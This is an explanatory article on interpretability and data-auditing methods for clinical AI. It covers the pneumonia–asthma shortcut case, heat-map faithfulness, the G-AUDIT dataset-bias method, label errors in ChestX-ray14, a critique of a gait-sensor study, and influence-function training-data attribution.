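# Interpretability tools for clinical AI models: training-data audits, test questions and the need for expert interpretation

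## What it means to inspect a clinical AI model

A clinical AI model is a trained program that turns patient data (images, records or text) into a prediction, classification or written answer that clinicians use in care. Developers, hospitals and regulators use interpretability tools to try to find out why a model gives the outputs it does. Some tools examine the data the model learned from. Others compute an explanation of a single output, or compare the model's outputs on cases chosen by the inspector. People want these tools because a model can do well in testing while relying on something other than the patient's disease, and the test score alone does not reveal this. A much-cited example is a set of pneumonia risk models from the 1990s.

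### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for mild cases, more comfortable. The group had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death from what doctors find early in the stay, such as age, pulse, blood tests, X-ray findings and other illnesses. One was a rule learner, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). It produces rules that anyone can read, for instance that a patient under 23 with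 blood oxygen above a certain level is at low risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner also linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was present in the data, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A model that rates such patients as low risk because fewer of them died could lead a hospital to send them home without the treatment they need to survive.

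Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule. The account comes from Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft who had worked on the original project and described the rule some twenty years later. He and his co-authors found the same pattern when they fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients, so the evidence for it does not depend on his memory. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, which the original team had not recognised.

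The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The usual measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2015 model reached 0.857, and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted findings, reached 0.843. The researchers tested both on a random sample of 4,352 patients from the same records whom they had kept out of training. The asthmatic patients in that sample had presumably received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a prediction of low risk for them was, on average, correct.

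The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. At one setting that met this standard, Ambrosino and colleagues' rule learner put 1,521 of the test patients (35%) in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. All 15 were being treated in hospital, so the count leaves out any patients who survived there but would have died at home.

Caruana (2017) remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a background in medicine to question the asthma rule. The modelling team took the rule to doctors, who explained that asthmatic patients watch their breathing, come in sooner and get aggressive care once they arrive. Without that explanation, the team might have dismissed the rule as noise or taken it for a discovery. The stronger claim that inspection tools are useful only with a panel of experts to interpret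 them needs other evidence, since a project meeting was enough here.

Another oddity in the 2015 model was that predicted risk did not vary for heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data held no values in that range because the database stored both normal and missing readings as zero. Recognizing this required knowledge of how the database encoded patients' charts, which a cardiologist would have no particular reason to have.

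### Models that people can read and models that need explaining

According to Caruana and colleagues, the project's most accurate model was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The team decided against using it on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had too. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no good way to find out what else the network had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive care. Rejecting the network meant accepting an AUC about 0.02 lower on these data. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was much wider, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression.

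These networks were tiny by present standards. Cooper and colleagues' network had about 600 weights, and they already listed the difficulty of inspecting a trained network as one of the method's weaknesses.

A person can read rules and logistic regression models directly, because what they read is what produces the prediction. The same is true of the 2015 model, a generalized additive model, which sums separate terms. Each term is a graph of how one finding, or one pair of findings, changes the risk. The terms are added on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p/(1−p). For a patient whose risk of dying is 10%, p/(1−p) is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and its natural logarithm is −2.197. In this model, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. Adding exactly one gives −1.197, which converts back to a risk of about 23% using 1/(1 + e^1.197). A negative term, such as the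 one for asthma, lowers the risk in the same way.

An expert can change the asthma term because it is separate from the model's other terms. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit to a model of the same type that gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and calls the edit conservative because one could argue for a higher risk. The inpatient records cannot show which of these values is right, so whoever edits the term is replacing the pattern in the data with medical judgement.

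Many radiology models are not readable in this way, and their users rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for a model's output. LIME, a widely used method, covers up parts of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a small readable model to the results. The small model is an approximation, so its faithfulness matters, meaning how closely it matches what the original model computes.

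Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. A heat map, which marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output, is plausible if it marks exactly the spot that a radiologist would have chosen, but it may still reflect little of the model's computation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes this as the more worrying kind of failure, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it. Conversely, if a model relies on scanner artefacts, a faithful explanation of it will look absurd.

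Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Some critics conclude from this weakness that high-stakes medicine should use only readable models. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how the output will change when the input does. This seems right, but the value of an explanation then depends on whether those predictions come true, which someone has to test.

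The researcher Anders Søgaard distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. The 2015 pneumonia model has very little inference opacity, since one can list the terms for any patient and add them up. But it still has a milder form of training opacity. Its graph for age jumps at about 67 and again at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say why. They suggest that retirement and a change of insurance may explain the earlier jump. They consider that the later one may arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or may be an artefact of the model.

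### What the inspector has to work with

The pneumonia models take a row of named findings from a patient's record and estimate risk as a probability. The names made the asthma pattern easy to spot. An image classifier takes the pixels of an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a label or score, but the pixels come without names for the features the model relies on. A language model takes text, such as a question about a patient, and writes an answer. Its inspector has neither named columns nor a fixed list of outputs, and rewording the input can change the answer.

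A typical fault of image classifiers is relying on a shortcut feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The 2026 review lists several examples. Models for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Models for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine, and mammography models relied on the look of one manufacturer's images. The chest drain is similar to asthma in the pneumonia records. Asthma is a real fact about the patient, but if the doctors were right, it was linked with survival because of what clinicians did. A model that depends on such a link will fail for patients who have not yet been treated.

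How an inspector can look for such faults depends on what they have access to. Someone with the training data can count cases. A table of deaths among patients with and without asthma would probably have exposed the pattern before anyone trained a model.

Behavioural probing means learning what a model does by feeding it chosen inputs and comparing its outputs, without looking inside it. A hospital that buys a commercial product may only be able to send it queries, but it can still submit the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predictions. Caruana's accounts of the neural network mention no such test, and say the team inferred its asthma pattern from the rules. The test would have been easy to run, but it would have covered only asthma, and the team was worried about features that nobody had thought to check.

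An inspector with the model's internal weights can follow its computation. Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps, needs this access because it works backwards from the output through the network to estimate which regions of the image contributed most. LIME only needs to query the model. An inspector who has the weights may still lack the training data, since developers have released the weights of many language models without the text used to train them.

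Machine-learning researchers also use "probing" in a different sense, to mean reading a network's internal signals, usually by training a small classifier on them. TCAV, which the same review describes, works similarly. It takes images that show some feature, such as a lung nodule with spiky edges, and images that do not, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the network's internal signals. Unlike behavioural probing, this requires access to the inside of the network.

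### What the model computes, where it is wrong, and what is true of patients

These are separate questions, and in the pneumonia case an answer to one leaves the others open.

What the model computes is the easiest thing to inspect. Anyone can see that the asthma term is negative, but the term is specific to this model and its inputs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model will change the remaining terms. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a model retrained with an additional feature highly correlated with asthma would likely show asthma raising the risk. So even a perfectly faithful reading of the term is not evidence that asthma protects anyone. Hatherley and colleagues report the more general point that explaining how a model reached an output does not show that a user ought to accept it.

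Whether the asthma term is a flaw depends on how the model is used. Caruana observes that keeping the term would improve forecasts for an insurer setting money aside for future care. The same term is dangerous when a doctor uses the model to decide whom to admit. Only the doctor's use relies on an assumption Cooper and colleagues had stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the asthmatic patients survived because of intensive care, the assumption is false for them, and counting the model's errors among inpatients could not reveal this.

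The hardest question is whether the pattern is true of patients, and the answer is less settled than the usual account suggests. The 2015 paper presents intensive care as the cause. Caruana's 2017 account qualifies nearly every step of the doctors' explanation with "probably". Neither text gives the share of asthmatic patients who went to intensive care. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) goes further and treats it as known that asthmatic patients have a higher risk of death from pneumonia.

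Later studies do not support that for patients admitted to hospital. In *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (2012), Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues studied 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic and found that 11.2% of the asthmatic patients died or needed intensive care, against 19.8% of the others. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 people with pneumonia over twelve years. Mortality was similar in patients with and without asthma, but only 139 had asthma, and they were on average nine years younger than the rest.

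Physicians writing in Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* propose a rival explanation, that the immune system in asthma is already on alert and clears an infection faster. If so, some of the advantage might remain for patients at home, whereas none would if early and intensive treatment were the whole reason for it.

Data on hospital patients cannot be used to distinguish between these. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home could settle the question, but Cooper and colleagues rule that out as unethical. They planned instead to use records from a study that had followed pneumonia patients in both settings, and to build models that predict the outcome separately for each setting.

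## Auditing medical datasets for misleading patterns

A training-data audit checks the data a model learns from for errors, gaps and misleading patterns. Counting deaths among pneumonia patients with and without asthma would have been a small audit. Auditors can do this work before anyone builds a model. They check which patients the data cover, how people or software produced the labels, and whether recorded details such as the hospital, camera or scanner correlate with the labels.

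Test data need the same check because they often come from the same collection as the training data, as in the pneumonia project, which can make the test score misleadingly high. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) estimated this effect using data on 207,487 patients from 13 clinical datasets, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and discharge summaries. The usual methods of training and testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average. The researchers attribute this to differences in how hospitals acquire data. For example, a patient whom doctors suspect of having interstitial lung disease (a group of diseases that inflame or scar the lungs) may get a scan with settings meant to confirm the diagnosis, while other patients get a general-purpose scan. A model could then pick up the doctors' suspicion from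 the settings.

### Which patients the data cover

The simplest audit compares the dataset with the patients on whom a hospital will use the model. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, summaries such as averages, percentiles and histograms are enough for recorded features, but auditors need a good estimate of the target population's characteristics. Groups within a dataset can also differ for good reasons. For example, diagnoses vary with age, but the choice of slide scanner should not. Even this simple audit therefore requires some medical and laboratory knowledge to decide which differences to expect.

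*State of abdominal CT datasets* reports that auditors of public imaging data have had no established checklist. The reviewers therefore adapted tools from related fields and rated each dataset as low, moderate or high risk in seven categories of bias. They excluded datasets with fewer than 100 public cases because nearly all of them would have been rated high risk. Where the documentation was insufficient for a rating, they wrote "not available".

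Gaps in a dataset's coverage can affect a model's accuracy. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites a meta-analysis of skin diagnosis that found an AUC gap of 0.07 between people with lighter skin (types I to III on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale) and people with darker skin (types IV to VI). Many skin-diagnosis datasets consist mostly of examples from people with lighter skin. Counting the examples from each group does not establish how many would be enough. To address this, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose AEquity, a measure based on learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the number of training examples.

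### How the labels were made

Labels in large medical datasets often come from hospital administrative records. *From admission to discharge*, a review of software that processes clinical text, reports that fewer than 29% of patients whom clinicians identify as having acute kidney injury have the matching diagnosis code in their record. If a developer uses the code as the label, more than 71% of these patients are labelled as healthy controls. The model then partly learns which patients get coded, and its test score will not reveal this if the test labels have the same gap. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* lists other sources of misleading patterns in records, including unequal access to care, uneven documentation and changes in coding practice. A label can also measure the wrong thing. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a case in which developers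 used health-care cost as a proxy for need.

ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, holds about 112,000 images with labels for 14 findings. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner inspected a sample of the images for *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020). For most findings, the share of positive labels that she judged correct was 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation had stated. Some of the errors came from the reports themselves, because radiologists write them to answer the referring doctor's question and may leave out findings that the ward staff already know about.

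A correct label can hide subgroups of patients on whom a model performs worse. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and Ré, 2020) describes this problem in ChestX-ray14, where the label "pneumothorax" covers patients with and without a chest drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the team identified them by looking at the images. Their model reached an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors most need the model to find the patients without a drain. The team concluded that models are likely to perform worse on hidden subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or visually subtle, or when an irrelevant feature such as a drain distinguishes the other cases.

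### A ruler in the photograph

Dermatologists sometimes lay a small ruler next to a mole before photographing it. They may do this more often when the mole worries them, in which case the ruler's presence partly reflects their suspicion. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of moles, divided as follows.

| | Cancer | Benign | Total | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |
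| No ruler | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |
| All photographs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Information theory can measure how much the ruler reveals about the label. The entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no label is H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p is the share of positives. It is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. For the whole dataset, p is 0.2 and H is 0.722 bits. H is 0.971 bits among photographs with a ruler and 0.469 bits among those without. The average of these, weighted by each group's share of the photographs, is 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.569 bits. Learning whether a photograph has a ruler therefore removes 0.722 − 0.569, or about 0.15 bits, roughly a fifth of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

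Suppose a model labels a mole as cancer whenever the photograph contains a ruler, and as benign otherwise. On these photographs it detects 120 of the 200 cancers and classifies 840 of the 1,000 cases correctly, with an AUC of 0.75. In a clinic that sees the same mix of patients but uses no rulers, the model labels every mole benign. It misses all the cancers, and its AUC falls to 0.5. Its accuracy falls only from 84% to 80%, because most moles are benign, so a hospital that tracked accuracy alone might not notice the problem.

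A real model would probably also use the mole's appearance, which would make its failure harder to see. Suppose that it adds the two kinds of evidence on the log-odds scale, and that within each diagnosis the ruler's presence is unrelated to the mole's appearance. The ruler is missing from 40% of cancers and 90% of benign moles, so its absence multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which subtracts 0.81 from the log-odds. If a mole's appearance justifies a risk of 50%, the model predicts 31% when there is no ruler. A clinic that refers patients above 40% would not refer this patient. AUC measured in that clinic would still look normal, because every patient there gets the same subtraction and their ranking does not change.

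### How G-AUDIT measures and ranks attributes

An auditor can make the table above by hand for one suspected attribute. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does this for every attribute in the dataset's records. It grew out of work on skin images in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) extended that work to text and tables.

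The method starts from the observation that an attribute must meet two conditions before it can serve as a shortcut. It has to go with the label, and the model has to be able to recover it from its input. Write X for the input (the photograph), A for the attribute (the ruler) and Y for the label (the diagnosis). The attribute's utility is the mutual information between attribute and label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

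In the ruler example, this is 0.15 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance, since an attribute with many categories will seem to carry some information by accident, and scale it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. The ruler would score about 0.21 on that scale. Computing utility requires only the labels and attributes, not a model.

Measuring detectability does require a model, though not the one that will make diagnoses. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts and trains a network on all but one to predict the attribute from the input. The network then predicts the attribute for the part it has not seen. After repeating this for each part, the auditor has a prediction Â for every case and computes MI(A; Â). If someone cropped the rulers out of the photographs, the ruler's utility would stay the same, but its detectability should be close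 to zero.

Cancer changes how a mole looks, and in this dataset cancers were photographed with rulers more often than benign moles were. A network that recognised cancer could therefore predict rulers with some success from the cropped photographs. To control for this, G-AUDIT trains separate attribute predictors for cancers and for benign moles. But Drenkow and colleagues then describe pooling the predictions before scoring them, which would bring the problem back in the ruler example. If the cropped photographs hold no clue to the ruler, the predictor for cancers does best by always answering "ruler", because 60% of them had one, and the predictor for benign moles does best by always answering "no ruler". Pooled, these answers match the diagnosis exactly, so they still carry 0.15 bits of information about the ruler. Scoring the two groups separately would avoid this.

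In other datasets, the inputs influence the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two causes of death, injury and disease. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the general population. Separating patients by outcome would create a link that is absent from the general population, so G-AUDIT trains one predictor on all patients for such data. The auditor has to know or assume whether the inputs influence the label or the label influences the inputs.

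In the last step, G-AUDIT ranks attributes by plotting their utility against their detectability, and those that are high on both are the first to investigate. The method has no threshold above which an attribute counts as dangerous, because the scores are not comparable between datasets.

The researchers run an optional calibration to express the scores in more familiar terms. They insert an artificial mark that a model cannot miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and make it agree with the label in a chosen share of cases. They train a model on these data, then test it first on data with the same pattern and then on data in which the mark always accompanies the wrong label. The fall in AUC is an approximate upper limit on the damage that an attribute of that utility could do. The second test corresponds to a clinic that puts rulers only beside benign moles, where a model that relied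 only on rulers would have an AUC of 0. This is harsher than testing the model in a clinic without rulers.

### Skin photographs, clinical notes and intensive-care records

The image test used the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with diagnoses grouped as malignant or benign. Drenkow and colleagues obtained these scores after excluding photographs with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
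|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before the audit, but the network could still predict the original dimensions, presumably from traces such as sharpness or framing. The pooling problem cannot explain these results, because the detectability scores are far higher than the diagnosis could produce. In the calibration, even an attribute with a utility of 0.05 lowered AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

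The bottom row shows that skin colour is fairly detectable but almost unrelated to the diagnosis in this collection, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. The model could still be less accurate on dark skin if it had seen too few examples. G-AUDIT does not measure this, so auditors have to check separately how well the dataset covers different skin colours.

For text, the researchers used 5,201 short passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins, and the task was to recognise language that stigmatises the patient. Each passage contains a keyword such as "claims" with ten words on either side. At least two people labelled each passage, because the keyword's meaning depends on context. "The patient claims to brush their teeth" casts doubt on the patient, while a passage about insurance claims does not. The passages fall into three groups, about the patient's credibility, compliance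 with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

Drenkow and colleagues point out that this does not rule out problems with race and sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these data were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that treats notes from either specialty differently will therefore also treat those groups differently. Black patients are more likely to be described in stigmatising language, so race helps predict the label. The researchers still want models to ignore race, because they aim to measure how common such language is, and a model that assumed the disparity could not measure it fairly.

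The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public American database, used to predict which patients would die. The attributes included drugs, ventilator use, ethnicity, insurance and markers for missing values. According to the calibration, some of them could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case. One easily detected attribute was a missing temperature, which the table stores as a negative number, much as the pneumonia database stored missing heart rates as zero.

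Other highly detectable attributes were ventilator use and the drugs dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin, which doctors give to support blood pressure. Patients who need these treatments are very ill, so the treatments are reasonable evidence that someone may die. But they also reflect staff decisions, as intensive care did for the patients with asthma, so a model that relies on them may make errors at a hospital that uses them differently.

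### From a suspicious attribute to a faulty model

G-AUDIT cannot distinguish artefacts from valid medical signs, because either can score highly on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone with domain expertise has to decide which is which. In the skin data, age has a higher utility than sex, which dermatologists would expect because skin cancer becomes more common with age. But a dermatologist may have no idea why image height is related to malignancy, and whoever assembled the collection is most likely to know. Drenkow and colleagues write that domain experts confirmed the shortcut risks in all three datasets, but do not describe who these experts were or how they reached their verdict, so the study is weak evidence about how much expert review adds.

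An audit also shows only what a model could learn, so the researchers took some steps to check what particular models had learned. They took a network trained to diagnose moles, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict each attribute. For year of collection, the network reached an F1 score of 0.981 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). For the intensive-care data, they ranked attributes by how detectable they were in the data and by how well they could be recovered in this way from a trained mortality model. The two rankings agreed well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the type of model used for the audit.

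The trained networks therefore contained the information that the audit had flagged as recoverable, but they may not have used it. The skin network also retained a good deal of information about the patient's sex (F1 0.768), although sex was nearly useless for the diagnosis. Finding out whether a model uses an attribute requires behavioural probing.

### A left-right imbalance in walking data

Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, tried using trained models to audit their dataset. The data came from *A Dataset of Clinical Gait Signals with Wearable Sensors* (Voisard, Barrois and colleagues), which contains recordings of 1,356 walks by 260 people with motion sensors on the head, the lower back and each foot. Sadeghsalehi trained the models to tell patients from healthy people. Each model assigns the four sensors attention weights that add up to 100% and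 determine how much each sensor contributes to the combined signal.

For recognising hip osteoarthritis, the right foot got a weight of 71.0% and the left foot 0.1%. For recognising a past stroke, the weights were 77.4% and 0.0%. This is strange, because clinicians assess both conditions by comparing the two sides of the body. Sadeghsalehi checked the dataset's description and reported that all 15 patients with disease in only one hip had it on the right, and that 47 stroke patients were affected on the right and two on the left.

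If that is correct, the dataset has a hidden subgroup. A disturbed step of the right foot would be a real sign of stroke in these patients, but almost nobody labelled "stroke" would have a weak left leg, and a model trained on this dataset might miss people who do. Stroke patients in other walking studies are more evenly divided between left and right. *Generating Personalized Lower-Limb Kinematics Across Walking Speeds Using Subject-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) included 11 patients affected on the left and 8 on the right, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Network-Based Hemiplegic Gait Detection Using an Inertial Sensor* included 7 affected on the left, 11 on the right and 3 on both sides.

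There are reasons to doubt the finding, however. Sadeghsalehi gives the stroke count as 47/2/0 under the heading "right/left/ambidextrous". "Ambidextrous" describes hand preference, so this may be a count of right-handed and left-handed patients, and 47 to 2 would not be a surprising ratio of the two. The count also adds up to 49, but he reports 47 stroke patients. The four groups he lists total 307 people, in a dataset of 260.

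The attention weights are not strong evidence either. Sadeghsalehi acknowledges a long dispute about whether such weights explain individual predictions, and responds by averaging them over all the test cases. But he trained only one model for each task. If both feet carry much the same information, a model may come to rely on either one depending on its random starting point, and averaging over patients would not reveal that. The test sets were also tiny, with two hip patients and eight stroke patients.

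His fourth comparison, between Parkinson's disease and stroke, fits the explanation poorly. The weight moved to the head (51.5%) and the left foot (46.8%), and the right foot got 1.5%. He suggests the model learned to ignore the right foot as a misleading signal. But if nearly every stroke patient had a weak right leg, the right foot should have been one of the best ways to distinguish them from Parkinson's patients.

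Retraining the models several times would show whether the preference for the right foot is stable. Looking up the side of each patient's stroke would answer the remaining questions. The study shows how an odd result from a model can prompt someone to recheck the data, but confirming the flaw depends on what one column in a table means.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

The attributes that G-AUDIT examined in the skin photographs do not include rulers or the pen marks that surgeons sometimes draw around a mole. Drenkow and colleagues say that their procedure would have found the chest drains in pneumothorax images automatically, and more efficiently than researchers looking at X-rays. This is true only if somebody has recorded which images contain a drain, and Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors had to do that by hand for ChestX-ray14. Sometimes a recorded attribute will stand in for an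 unrecorded one. If only one clinic used rulers, image size might point to that clinic, and an auditor who then opened the pictures would see the rulers.

Documentation standards are meant to get more of this information written down while the people who collected the data still remember it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes that the makers of any dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. STANDING Together, an international project, published recommendations for health data in 2024. It recommends that people who publish a dataset describe which groups of patients it includes and leaves out, and how the data came about, and that people who use one check whether it suits their purpose and report its limitations.

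A datasheet could name the clinics and cameras, which would give an auditor a place to start, even though its writer might not think to mention rulers. In the walking data, one sentence would have been enough to explain whether "right" refers to a hand or to a paralysed leg.

Documentation also goes out of date as other researchers find faults or add labels, and people who download the original files may never see the new labels. Jiménez-Sánchez et al. (2025) built a prototype "living review" of medical imaging datasets that links each dataset to later research on it. They argue that somebody has to manage a dataset for as long as people use it.

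## Tracing a model's outputs back to its training data

G-AUDIT works on a dataset that the auditor holds, with the attributes already in columns. A language model, however, may have learned from billions of words of running text, and a model of hospital records from hundreds of thousands of patients. People outside the developer usually cannot see this material, and nobody could read all of it. Researchers therefore often start with an output and try to identify the training examples it came from, which is called training-data attribution. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as the problem of predicting how a model's behavior would change if its training data were changed.

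### Retraining without one example

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected a model's output is to remove it, retrain the model from scratch and compare the outputs. If a model classifies an X-ray as normal, but classifies it as abnormal after retraining without a certain image, that image made the difference. Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, which is usually impractical, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues spent four days training a model on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. Retraining it without each patient in turn would take about 2,500 years on the same computers.

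A network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A model retrained without a particular example may therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to that example. A careful test would train many models with the example and many without it.

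### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Training looks for the parameter values θ* that give the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. If training example j gets a little extra weight ε, the lowest point moves slightly, and calculus gives the direction and distance. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, derive the effect on the loss for a test case k:

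dL_k/dε ≈ −∇L_k(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_j(θ*)

The gradient ∇L_j shows how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter, and ∇L_k does the same for the test case. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. Its inverse converts the training example's gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. A positive result means that giving the training example more weight makes the model worse on the test case.

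Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for θ days. Its loss for a patient who stays x days is ½(x − θ)², so training sets θ to the average stay. Suppose also that 100 training patients average 5 days, one of them stayed 11 days, and a new patient stays 3 days. The gradient of the loss is θ − x, which is −6 for the 11-day patient and 2 for the new one, and the second derivative, H, is 1. The influence of the 11-day patient on the new patient's loss is therefore −(2 × 1 × −6) = 12. Removing one patient of 100 means setting ε to −1/100, so the formula predicts that the new patient's loss will fall by 0.12. Recomputing the average without the 11-day patient gives 4.94 days, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.881, a drop of 0.119.

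The estimate is good here because one patient in 100 is a small change. With only four training patients, who stayed 2, 3, 4 and 11 days, the formula predicts that the loss will drop by 3, although it was only 2 to begin with.

H is hard to compute for a real network because it has a row and a column for every parameter. ResNet18, a fairly small image network, has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 121 trillion entries. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains that each new query also requires computing the gradients of the whole training set again, unless the auditor stores compressed versions of them. Researchers reduce the computation by using only the diagonal of H or only the network's last layer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, a method that requires less computation and omits H. It multiplies the gradients of the two examples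 at several saved stages of training and adds up the results.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers the Hessian calculation intractable at the scale of its models and instead retrieves the training passages that most resemble an output. The paper acknowledges that this does not estimate the effect of removing those passages from training, so the model might have written the same sentence without them.

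These shortcuts add error to a formula that is already approximate. The formula assumes that training ended exactly at the lowest point of the training loss, but developers of large networks often stop earlier. Jørgensen and colleagues cite evidence that one common approximation becomes less accurate as networks grow. Different methods can also identify different training examples as influential, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. The best safeguard is to compare a method's results with those of actually retraining the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement with retrained models for its own method, and an auditor would want the same check on any medical model before relying on the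 method's ranking.

### When no single example is responsible

Sometimes no training example has much effect on an output. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied image generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. They built 24 of these generators from separate parts, so that they could switch off every part trained on a given picture without retraining. For each generated image, they measured the largest change they could cause by leaving out one picture, one person or one artist. This change shrank as the training sets grew. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whatever they left out. They confirmed the trend on a small scale by training 1,280 models, each without one picture.

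Resemblance also became a worse guide as the training sets grew. Dai and Gifford could more often remove the training picture closest to an output and still get an output that resembled the removed picture.

The pneumonia project suggests why this result matters for medicine, although the models tested here were not clinical. Leaving out any one asthmatic patient would hardly have changed the asthma term, but leaving out all of them would have removed the pattern. Shortcut features usually come from groups of examples like this, so an auditor needs to identify what the most influential examples have in common.

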